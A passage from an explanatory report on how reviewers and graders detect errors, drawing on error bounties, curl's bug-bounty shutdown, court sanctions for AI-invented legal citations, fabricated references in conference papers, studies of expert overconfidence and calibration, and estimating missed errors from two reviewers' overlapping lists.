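Expert time makes such an experiment expensive, especially when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 385 independent readings of wrong answers under each contract. If a fifth of the answers are wrong and every answer takes an hour to read, each contract would require more than 1,900 hours. At $100 an hour, comparing just the flat fee with the bounty would cost about $385,000 before any bonuses. Making half of the answers wrong would reduce this to about $154,000, but it would also make graders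 more suspicious under both contracts, which could hide the effect of the bounty. An organisation that already pays specialists to grade AI work could avoid most of this cost by offering a bounty to a random half of them.

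## Bounties and penalties in professional practice

Some professionals already work under incentives like these. ERROR, a project led from the University of Bern, pays specialists extra for the errors they find in published papers. Software projects pay outsiders who report security flaws, and courts punish lawyers who file briefs with invented citations. Nobody assigned these incentives at random, so we can't know how the same people would have checked without them. But the stakes are higher than in most experiments, and people are doing their usual kind of work.

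### Paying specialists to recheck published papers

The psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues launched ERROR, short for Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research, in February 2024. Its reviewers check highly cited papers, mainly in psychology, for errors in code, statistical analyses and citations, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*.

The project combines a fee with a bounty. Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* reports a base rate of up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,100) per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that increases with the size of the errors. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports a different scale, in which a reviewer earns at least $285 for finding nothing, more than $1,000 for finding significant errors, and another $2,835 if the review leads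 to a recommendation to retract the paper.

A reviewer who honestly reports that a paper is sound still receives the base fee. Authors receive 250 francs for preparing files and answering queries, and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. The second payment gives them a small financial reason to contest a false report.

The bonus alone may not keep a reviewer reading for long. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's figures, a reviewer earns about $715 more for finding a significant error than for finding nothing. Suppose a reviewer has found nothing after ten hours and sees a 20% chance of finding a significant error in the next ten. Continuing would earn the reviewer an average of $143 more, or about $14 an hour. A specialist who continues probably has other reasons, such as curiosity or professional pride.

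ERROR planned 100 reviews over four years. It posted its first in May 2024, and that August it was aiming to have 20 papers assigned to reviewers. Elson had reported sending almost 60 invitations a few months after the launch. Each review needs both a willing specialist and the agreement of the paper's authors, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Authors who suspect a serious mistake in their paper have more reason to refuse, which would make the reviewed papers look better than the literature as a whole.

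One review found errors that the journal's editor decided did not warrant a correction, according to The Transmitter, which interviewed the people involved. ERROR's organisers expect most published research to contain some errors and pay bonuses even for minor ones, according to *The ERROR project*. A total count of errors would therefore be a poor measure of how many papers reached a wrong conclusion.

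It also would not give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers overlooked. Having two reviewers read the same paper separately would allow a rough estimate. If one finds six errors and the other finds five, with three in common, the second reviewer has caught half of the errors the first one found. If that is also the second reviewer's catch rate for the whole paper, it contains about ten errors, and the two reviewers together have missed about two. The true number would be higher if some errors are hard for both reviewers to see.

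### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

A software project that offers a bug bounty pays people who report a real security flaw and usually pays nothing for other reports. The project gets many people to look at its code without hiring them, but it doesn't learn which parts they have examined, because someone who finds no flaw has nothing to submit.

The open-source project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ran a bug bounty from April 2019 to January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that fake and AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the project's security team. Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in a blog post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg* that bad reports took a serious mental toll and were sometimes slow to debunk. He also complained that many reporters tried to twist whatever they found into a critical vulnerability.

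The signal detection model predicts a flood like this when reporters lose nothing by submitting false reports, and AI has greatly reduced the time needed to write them. Suppose a valid report earns $500, and writing one by hand takes five hours, which the reporter values at $100 in total. Writing it pays only if it has more than a 20% chance of being valid. If AI cuts the work to six minutes, worth $2, a chance of one in 250 is enough to break even. At that rate, developers who need an hour to debunk each false report would spend 249 hours doing so for every valid report.

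In the model, a grader becomes more willing to object, but an open bounty also attracts new reporters. Suppose skilled reporters send 40 reports a year, ten of them valid. Newcomers who have an AI tool but know little about the code send another 200, four of them valid. The share of valid reports drops from 25% to about 6%, even though the skilled reporters are as careful as before. We therefore can't use curl's experience to estimate how many more false alarms a fixed group of graders would raise under a bounty. An employer could keep out newcomers by offering a bounty only to graders it had already vetted, but those graders might still object more readily.

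curl tried to discourage bad reports, but many reporters had little to lose. According to LWN, it asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People whom it banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree, but not well enough to stop the flood. A grader who works under contract and puts their name to every verdict can't avoid a penalty so easily.

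AI also helped people find real flaws. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted submissions that had led to corrections. Rejecting everything written with AI would have excluded those. Requiring a small deposit, refunded for any valid report, would make false reports costly again, but it would also discourage some people with genuine findings.

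### Lawyers who file invented citations

Lawyers have more to lose than an anonymous bug reporter because they sign their filings, and a judge can fine them or suspend them from practising before the court. Some still cite cases that an AI system made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about such filings, which had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

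Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted four American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. The worldwide total is still rising, but more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, although some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

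A separate Canadian count, Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), lists 104 decisions for 2025 and 146 for 2026 up to late September. About 77% of the Canadian cases ended with a warning or no recorded sanction.

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, shows how little checking can go into such a filing. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation. The court warned him that he still had to verify his cases, but he then filed another brief that cited an invented case.

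The lawyer said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself. Looking up five of the 60 at random would have given him a 75% chance of finding a fake. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

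Most financial penalties are much smaller. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to look up every citation in a brief and values that time at $600. Checking is financially worthwhile only if skipping it carries more than a 20% risk of a $3,000 penalty. Possible harm to the client and the lawyer's reputation gives the lawyer more reason to check, but one who has filed many briefs without trouble may think the risk is close to zero.

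Even lawyers who have just been caught sometimes file more invented cases. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more of them. In another New York case, the court sanctioned a company and its lawyer in September 2025 for several kinds of misconduct. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that the company then filed AI-written motions with invented cases, and did so again when opposing further sanctions in April 2026. Penalties don't stop everyone, but these repeat offenders are a poor guide to how often penalties work, because a lawyer who starts checking carefully after a fine adds no new entry to the database.

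### Why the number of cases is not a miss rate

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* didn't look up the cases, so his filings provide little evidence about how often lawyers miss errors when they do check. Hicks distinguishes citations to cases that don't exist, which a free online lookup can expose, from citations to real cases that don't support the lawyer's point. Catching the second kind takes careful reading, and even a conscientious reader may get it wrong.

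The second kind of mistake is closer to the plausible errors that graders of AI work have to catch. Both kinds can occur in one filing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, lawyers in New York relied on research by ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists ten fabricated and seven misrepresented items of case law in their submissions. The lawyers initially stood by the fake cases and gave the court supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

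Charlotin includes a case only when a court has discussed the use of AI, and generally only when it has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. He therefore has no record of the fakes that lawyers removed before filing or that no court noticed, or of how many citations lawyers checked. The number of cases can rise or fall whether lawyers are getting better or worse at checking.

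| Year | Drafts with an invented citation | Share that lawyers catch | Filed with the citation | Cases, if courts notice half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 90% | 300 | 150 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 75% | 250 | 125 |

In the second year lawyers catch a larger share of the fakes, but the number of cases rises because more lawyers use AI. In the third year the AI makes fewer mistakes, so the number of cases falls even though lawyers catch a smaller share.

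The recent decline in Charlotin's count could have a similar cause. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, which found that new language models almost never cite academic sources that don't exist. If they also rarely invent court cases, fewer fake citations would reach the courts even if lawyers checked no more carefully than before.

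Subtler mistakes may remain. Hicks cites a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A judge who reads a weak argument usually has no reason to suspect AI, so Charlotin's list probably includes few such errors. A lawyer who missed one would probably face no penalty.

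### Invented references in accepted papers

Academic reviewers work under different incentives, because they usually aren't penalised for an invented reference, while the authors are. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that one Korean researcher was banned from publishing in a journal for three years after errors were found in 17 of a paper's roughly 40 references. It also reports that Cho Kyung-hyun, a leading AI researcher, publicly apologised for invented references in a paper he co-authored. That paper had passed peer review at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

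In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers. They work for GPTZero, which sells the detection tool they used, so they had a commercial interest in finding fakes, but the company's staff also checked each flagged reference by hand and confirmed that 100 were invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 53 affected papers, while The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives 51. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

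*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. A program compared reference titles with databases of published work, and the researchers checked the unmatched ones by hand. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

A much larger audit covered half a million papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science. According to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), researchers led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked the 21.6 million references that had a DOI, a permanent digital identifier.

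| Papers | Number checked | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 (1.1%) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 (0.3%) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 (2.6%) |
| EMNLP 2025 alone | 4,167 | 154 (3.7%) |
| Five scientific fields, January 2023 to March 2026 | 500,000 | 619 suspected (0.1%) |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because each audit could find only some of the fakes. Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI, so it would have missed invented references without one. Sakai and colleagues concentrated on references that named an ACL conference or the main preprint server, and they describe their count as a lower bound. The increase over time is easier to trust because each team used the same method for every year. Topaz's team found suspect references in 6.3 of every 10,000 papers in 2023 and in 23 of every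 10,000 in early 2026.

Automatic checks also raise false alarms. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, but they could confirm an invented reference in only 295. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would have wrongly rejected nine for each one with a fake. The researchers confirmed a fake in only about 5% of papers with one flagged reference, but in 61% of those with four. Two experts checked a random sample of 400 references from Topaz's audit and confirmed that 85.8% were invented. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most of the suspicious references it examined were real, but identified 30 invented ones in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

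An invented reference doesn't prove that AI wrote the paper. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. In that case, they have failed to check an entry from a source that people normally trust.

The audits found invented references in papers that several experts had reviewed, but they can't show what share of such papers reviewers catch. About 1% of the accepted NeurIPS papers contained an invented reference. That could happen if 2% of comparable submissions did and reviewers stopped half of them, or if 1.05% did and reviewers stopped one in 20. Reviewers may not have looked up the references at all. Sakai and colleagues write that reviewers often have to assess many papers on unfamiliar topics in limited time, and that some conferences can reject a reviewer's own submissions if their reviews are late. That penalty gives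 reviewers a strong reason to finish on time, but they have no similar reason to check the bibliography.

A conference could measure the catch rate by checking every reference at submission, withholding the results until the reviews were in, and asking reviewers to mark the references they had looked up. Suppose 100 submissions each contained one invented reference, and reviewers looked up 20 of these and recognised 18 as fake. The catch rate would be 18% overall, but 90% for the references they had looked up. The conference would then know that getting more references checked, by paying people to do it or using software, would help much more than finding reviewers with more expertise.

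## How well graders judge their own checking

A grader who reads every line of an answer but misses an error doesn't know what to recheck, and may feel as sure of that verdict as of any other. This differs from skipping the bibliography, when a reviewer knows which references are still unchecked. If graders could tell which of their verdicts were doubtful, an employer could send those to a second reader and rely on the rest.

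### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is the match between how sure graders are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated grader is 80% sure of each of 50 verdicts, about 40 will be right. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of verdicts that are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how much more confident a grader is in right verdicts than in wrong ones.

Suppose two graders judge the same five answers, and both get the first three right and the last two wrong.

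| Verdict | Outcome | Grader A's confidence | Grader B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 60% | 98% |
| 2 | Right | 60% | 96% |
| 3 | Right | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | Wrong | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | Wrong | 60% | 83% |
| Average | 60% right | 60% | 92% |

Grader A is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't help identify which verdicts are wrong. Grader B is overconfident by 32 percentage points but less sure of the two wrong verdicts than of the three right ones, so a supervisor with time to recheck two verdicts could correct both mistakes by choosing those with the lowest ratings. With Grader A, the supervisor would have to choose at random and would find fewer than one of the two mistakes on average.

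Grader B's fault is also easier to fix. A supervisor who knows that the ratings are too high can lower them all, much as Epping and colleagues corrected people's estimates of how likely a cell was to be cancerous. This kind of correction would not help with Grader A.

Doctors training in internal medicine resembled Grader B in an experiment reported in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*. They were clearly more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones, but a doctor's average confidence barely predicted their average accuracy (R² = 0.03, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Their doubts also had little effect on whether they wanted help. They wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

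### From doubts about verdicts to a count of misses

A grader can be confident in each verdict and still expect some of them to be wrong. In the batch of 100 answers at the start, the grader accepted 85, of which ten were wrong. A calibrated grader would be about 88% sure of each accepted answer on average, and so would expect about ten of the 85 to be wrong. A grader who was 97% sure of each would expect only two or three errors.

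This sum works only if the grader has given a separate verdict on each item. A reviewer of a long report doesn't know how many errors it contains, and the number already found is a poor guide to how many remain. Finding eight errors could mean that the reviewer was thorough or that the report is full of mistakes.

Even when graders have doubts, their final marks may not show them, since the experts in the study by Dong and colleagues often disagreed with a score without changing their own. An employer who wants to know about these doubts therefore has to ask about them separately.

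### Physicians, dentists and hard cases

Confidence can stay high when accuracy falls sharply. In an experiment published in 2013, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. They received the information in stages and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 after each stage.

| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
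| More difficult | 5.8% | 6.4 |

If a rating of 7.2 means 72% sure, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. They asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, so they noticed some of the difficulty. But physicians who were more confident asked for fewer additional diagnostic tests, so misplaced confidence could keep them from getting a result that would have shown their mistake.

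The experiment used only four cases, and almost everyone failed the two hard ones, so it exaggerates how far confidence and accuracy usually diverge. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports a milder version of the same pattern. On the easiest case, 70% of participants answered correctly and average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On the hardest, only 35% answered correctly, but confidence averaged 6.3, slightly higher than on another case that 54% got right.

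Neither result shows whether experts are worse judges of themselves than novices. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) compared board-certified dermatologists, dermatology residents and medical students on the same task. The 67 participants looked at photographs of skin conditions, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%.

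| Group | Overconfidence | Link between confidence and correctness (gamma) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 6.3 points | 0.35 |
| Residents | 5.5 points | 0.23 |
| Medical students | 14.8 points | 0.07 |

Gamma measures sensitivity. To calculate it, researchers pair each of a person's right answers with each of the wrong ones, leaving out pairs with equal confidence. A gamma of 0 means the right answer had the higher confidence rating in half the pairs, and a gamma of 1 means it did in all of them. The dermatologists' 0.35 corresponds to about 68% of pairs, and the students' 0.07 to about 54%, which was not significantly better than chance.

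Participants with more training tended to be less overconfident and have better sensitivity, although dermatologists and residents did not differ significantly on either measure. Dermatologists' choices about what to do next were more closely related to their confidence than residents' choices were. But even the dermatologists were far from knowing which diagnoses were wrong. Across all three groups, participants missed the melanoma and recommended no action in about 12% of readings of melanoma images. The groups were small, and all participants were volunteers.

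Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* describes a 2005 study in which medical students, residents and faculty internists diagnosed difficult written cases. Confidence matched correctness in 78% of cases for the students, 63% for the residents and 64% for the faculty. These figures don't show that the students would be better graders, because being wrong and unsure counts as a match. Someone who recognised almost none of the diseases and always admitted it would score nearly 100% but be useless as a grader.

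### When experts are wrong, they can be surer

Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, found that experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident on average than non-experts, and more confident in their correct answers. But the experts were at least as confident as non-experts in their wrong answers, and their confidence was a similarly poor guide to which answers were right.

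An invented example shows how both can be true.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right | 80% | 50% |
| Average confidence when right | 92% | 75% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 82% | 70% |
| Average confidence overall | 90% | 72.5% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 22.5 points |

The expert makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the novice and has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. But a supervisor who rechecked only verdicts with less than 80% confidence would probably recheck most of the novice's mistakes and skip many of the expert's. An organisation that relies on experts to say when they are unsure could miss the errors that most need rechecking.

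Feedback might explain why the dermatologists' confidence was somewhat informative, though neither comparison tested this. A dermatologist who suspects a melanoma can send a sample to a laboratory and soon learn whether it is one. Similarly, weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and programmers can run their code. But climate scientists may wait decades to learn whether a projection was right, and investors get results quickly but can't easily separate skill from luck.

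Graders of AI work often receive feedback only on the answers they flag. If specialists review only those answers, the grader in the first batch will learn that five of the 15 flags were mistaken but hear nothing about the ten misses. The grader would seem to have made five mistakes in 100 verdicts, when the true number was 15. Having a second reader check some of the accepted answers, and telling the grader the results, would correct this impression.

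### Feeling like an expert

Knowing a lot about a subject and feeling knowledgeable about it can have opposite effects. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, studied "overclaiming", or claiming to know about things that don't exist. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, they asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, whatever their actual knowledge.

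In a later experiment with biological terms, self-described experts still overclaimed after a warning that some of the terms were made up. To test whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming, the researchers then randomly assigned people an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable about American geography and were more likely to claim to know places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

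These participants had rated their own expertise, so the results don't show that qualified specialists overclaim. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) distinguished true expertise from self-perceived expertise and found that true experts were less likely to overclaim, while people who saw themselves as experts were more likely to. The journal's newsletter, OBHDP (2024), describes the protection that true expertise provides as modest, based on 17 studies.

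AI systems sometimes invent theorems and references, and a grader who overclaims knowledge could accept one as familiar. The referees in First Proof's second batch did not accept the false theorem in problem 4, but they were specialists in that exact subject. A mathematician from a neighbouring subfield might feel just as familiar with the subject but be less able to tell that the theorem was false.

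Real training can also leave people with an outdated sense of what they know. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil tested how well people judge their ability to explain things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how such experiments usually work. People rate how well they understand something, write a detailed explanation of how it works, and then rate their understanding again. A drop in the second rating suggests the first was too high.

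People with more education accurately judged how well they could explain generally familiar topics, but they too overrated their ability to explain topics from their own college major. *The Curse of Expertise* attributes this to people not realising how much detail they have forgotten. The "experts" had studied a subject at college, so active researchers might do better in the fields they use every day. But a grader often has to rely on something learned years ago. A mathematician may remember a famous theorem's conclusion but forget one of its conditions, and the error in ChatGPT's proof for problem 5 depended on such a detail.

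Having graders write out why a step holds before they rate their confidence could expose such gaps, as writing an explanation did in these experiments. Doing this for every line of a proof would take too long, but graders could do it for the two or three steps on which the result depends.

Experts may also misjudge what has influenced them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which estate agents and undergraduates valued properties after seeing manipulated listing prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the prices affected their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it. A grader's assurance that an AI's verdict had no effect is therefore weak evidence.

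### Expert status or hard items?

Difficult items appear to contribute more to overconfidence than expert status does. The same internists were more than three times as overconfident on difficult cases as on easier ones. When dermatologists and students judged the same images, the dermatologists were less overconfident. Han and Dunning likewise found less overconfidence among experts.

Some of the overconfidence seen on hard items comes from how researchers define "hard". If they pick cases that nearly everyone gets wrong, anyone whose confidence stays well above zero will look badly overconfident. Many of these cases are hard because a wrong answer looks right. Plausible errors are hard in the same way, so graders have little reason to feel less sure when they accept one.

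Expert status could still add to the problem by making people feel that they know more than they do. The geography quiz is the best evidence because the researchers assigned it at random, but it manipulated how knowledgeable people felt and gave nobody a professional title. Researchers can't assign professional expertise at random, so when they compare real experts with novices, other differences between the groups could always explain the results. The evidence suggests that actual knowledge reduces overconfidence on average, while feeling knowledgeable increases it. Experts who grade outside their own subfield may feel knowledgeable without having the relevant knowledge.

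### Confidence in an AI's answers

Longer AI explanations can make people more confident without helping them recognise wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely an AI system's answers were to be correct. The participants saw the question and the system's explanation, but not the probability the system assigned to its answer.

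Steyvers and colleagues measured sensitivity by the area under the curve, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the systems' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations therefore did not convey much of the information in those probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

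In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. The longest versions were typically about 60 to 115 words. The shortest were about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident after reading longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their sensitivity was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest.

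People were less confident when the system's explanation expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that expresses doubt whenever its internal probability is low, by keeping only the ratings for explanations whose wording matched that probability. Calibration and sensitivity both improved. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they did not choose the right answer more often, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. A grader who only has to send doubtful answers for further checks could benefit more. But matching the wording to the internal probability can't expose a mistake to which the system assigns a high probability.

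The results may not apply to experts such as the radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, because most participants were not specialists and the systems, which included GPT-3.5, are now old.

### People who count their own mistakes

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once per problem. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved, which is close to estimating how many errors they had missed.

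| | Problems right (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 |
| Participants' estimate for ChatGPT alone | 17.7 |

The average participant thought they had got three or four of the 20 problems wrong, but they had got seven wrong. Before starting, they had expected to score about 16, so working through the problems without being told the answers did not lower their estimate.

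Participants overrated ChatGPT by about four problems, slightly more than they overrated themselves, so much of their overconfidence may have been confidence in ChatGPT. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question and often accepted the answer without checking it. A person who copies an answer has little to judge it by except their general opinion of the system.

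People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. Familiarity with AI tools, one of the four things that people call expertise, did not help them see their own mistakes. Participants misjudged their performance even though, according to the university, the researchers had promised them extra money for accurate self-assessment. The first study can't show that ChatGPT caused the overconfidence, because the comparison group, which solved an average of 9.5 problems without AI, came from an earlier sample. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that a second study with 452 people replicated the findings.

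People who use AI can also underrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people practised under one of five conditions, four of which involved AI, and then predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Every group did better than it had predicted, by 0.5 to 0.9 questions on average. People who had used AI without further support underestimated themselves slightly less than those who had not used it, but neither underestimation nor sensitivity differed significantly between the conditions. The tasks and tests in the two experiments were too different to show why people overrated themselves in one experiment but not in the other.

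Physicians may become slightly more confident even when the AI supporting them is fictitious. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found this small increase among physicians and medical students diagnosing ear conditions. The most experienced group was the most accurate and the most confident, so comparing confidence between groups gave some indication of their accuracy.

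### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

An employer can use the overlap between reviewers' separate lists of errors to estimate how much they missed, instead of relying on the reviewers' own estimates. The earlier example of two ERROR reviewers reading the same paper used this method. Suppose two specialists separately check a long AI-written report. The first finds 12 genuine errors and the second finds 10. Six errors are on both lists, so together they have found 16.

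The general formula for the estimate is

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / errors in common = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

That would leave about four errors that neither reviewer has seen. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them and count the marked fish in a second catch.

The lists can also test how well reviewers judge what they missed. Suppose the first reviewer guesses, before seeing the second list, that they missed one error. The second list contains four genuine errors that the first reviewer overlooked, so the guess was too low whether or not the formula is accurate. The formula adds an estimated four errors that neither reviewer found, which brings the first reviewer's estimated misses to eight.

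With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had found five errors in common, the estimated total would be 24, and with seven in common it would be about 17. False alarms also distort the estimate. If each list had two more entries that were false alarms, the formula would give (14 × 12) / 6 = 28, so someone has to confirm the errors before using the formula.

A more serious problem is that the formula, like the calculation by Dekoninck and colleagues, assumes that reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose the report contains 30 errors, and ten of them are so plausible that neither reviewer can see them. The reviewers catch 60% and 50% of the other 20, which again produces lists of 12 and ten with six in common. The estimate is still 20 errors, with four unseen, and the reviewers can't tell from their lists that 14 are actually unseen.

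The estimate can be too low even if each reviewer has some chance of catching every error. Suppose that ten of the 30 errors are easy and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching any one of them, while the other 20 are plausible errors that each reviewer has a 15% chance of catching. Each reviewer would find about 12 errors, and between eight and nine would be on both lists. The formula would put the total at about 17, suggesting that only one or two errors remained, when between 14 and 15 would remain. The overlap is large because both reviewers are good at finding easy errors, and it makes them look more thorough than they are.

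Reviewers who discuss the report before handing in their lists will also list more of the same errors, which lowers the estimate further. If they instead divide the work, with one concentrating on the statistics and the other on the citations, their lists may share only two errors, which would raise the formula's estimate to 60. Choosing reviewers with different knowledge therefore makes the estimate harder to interpret, even though they are more likely to find errors that two similar specialists would both miss.
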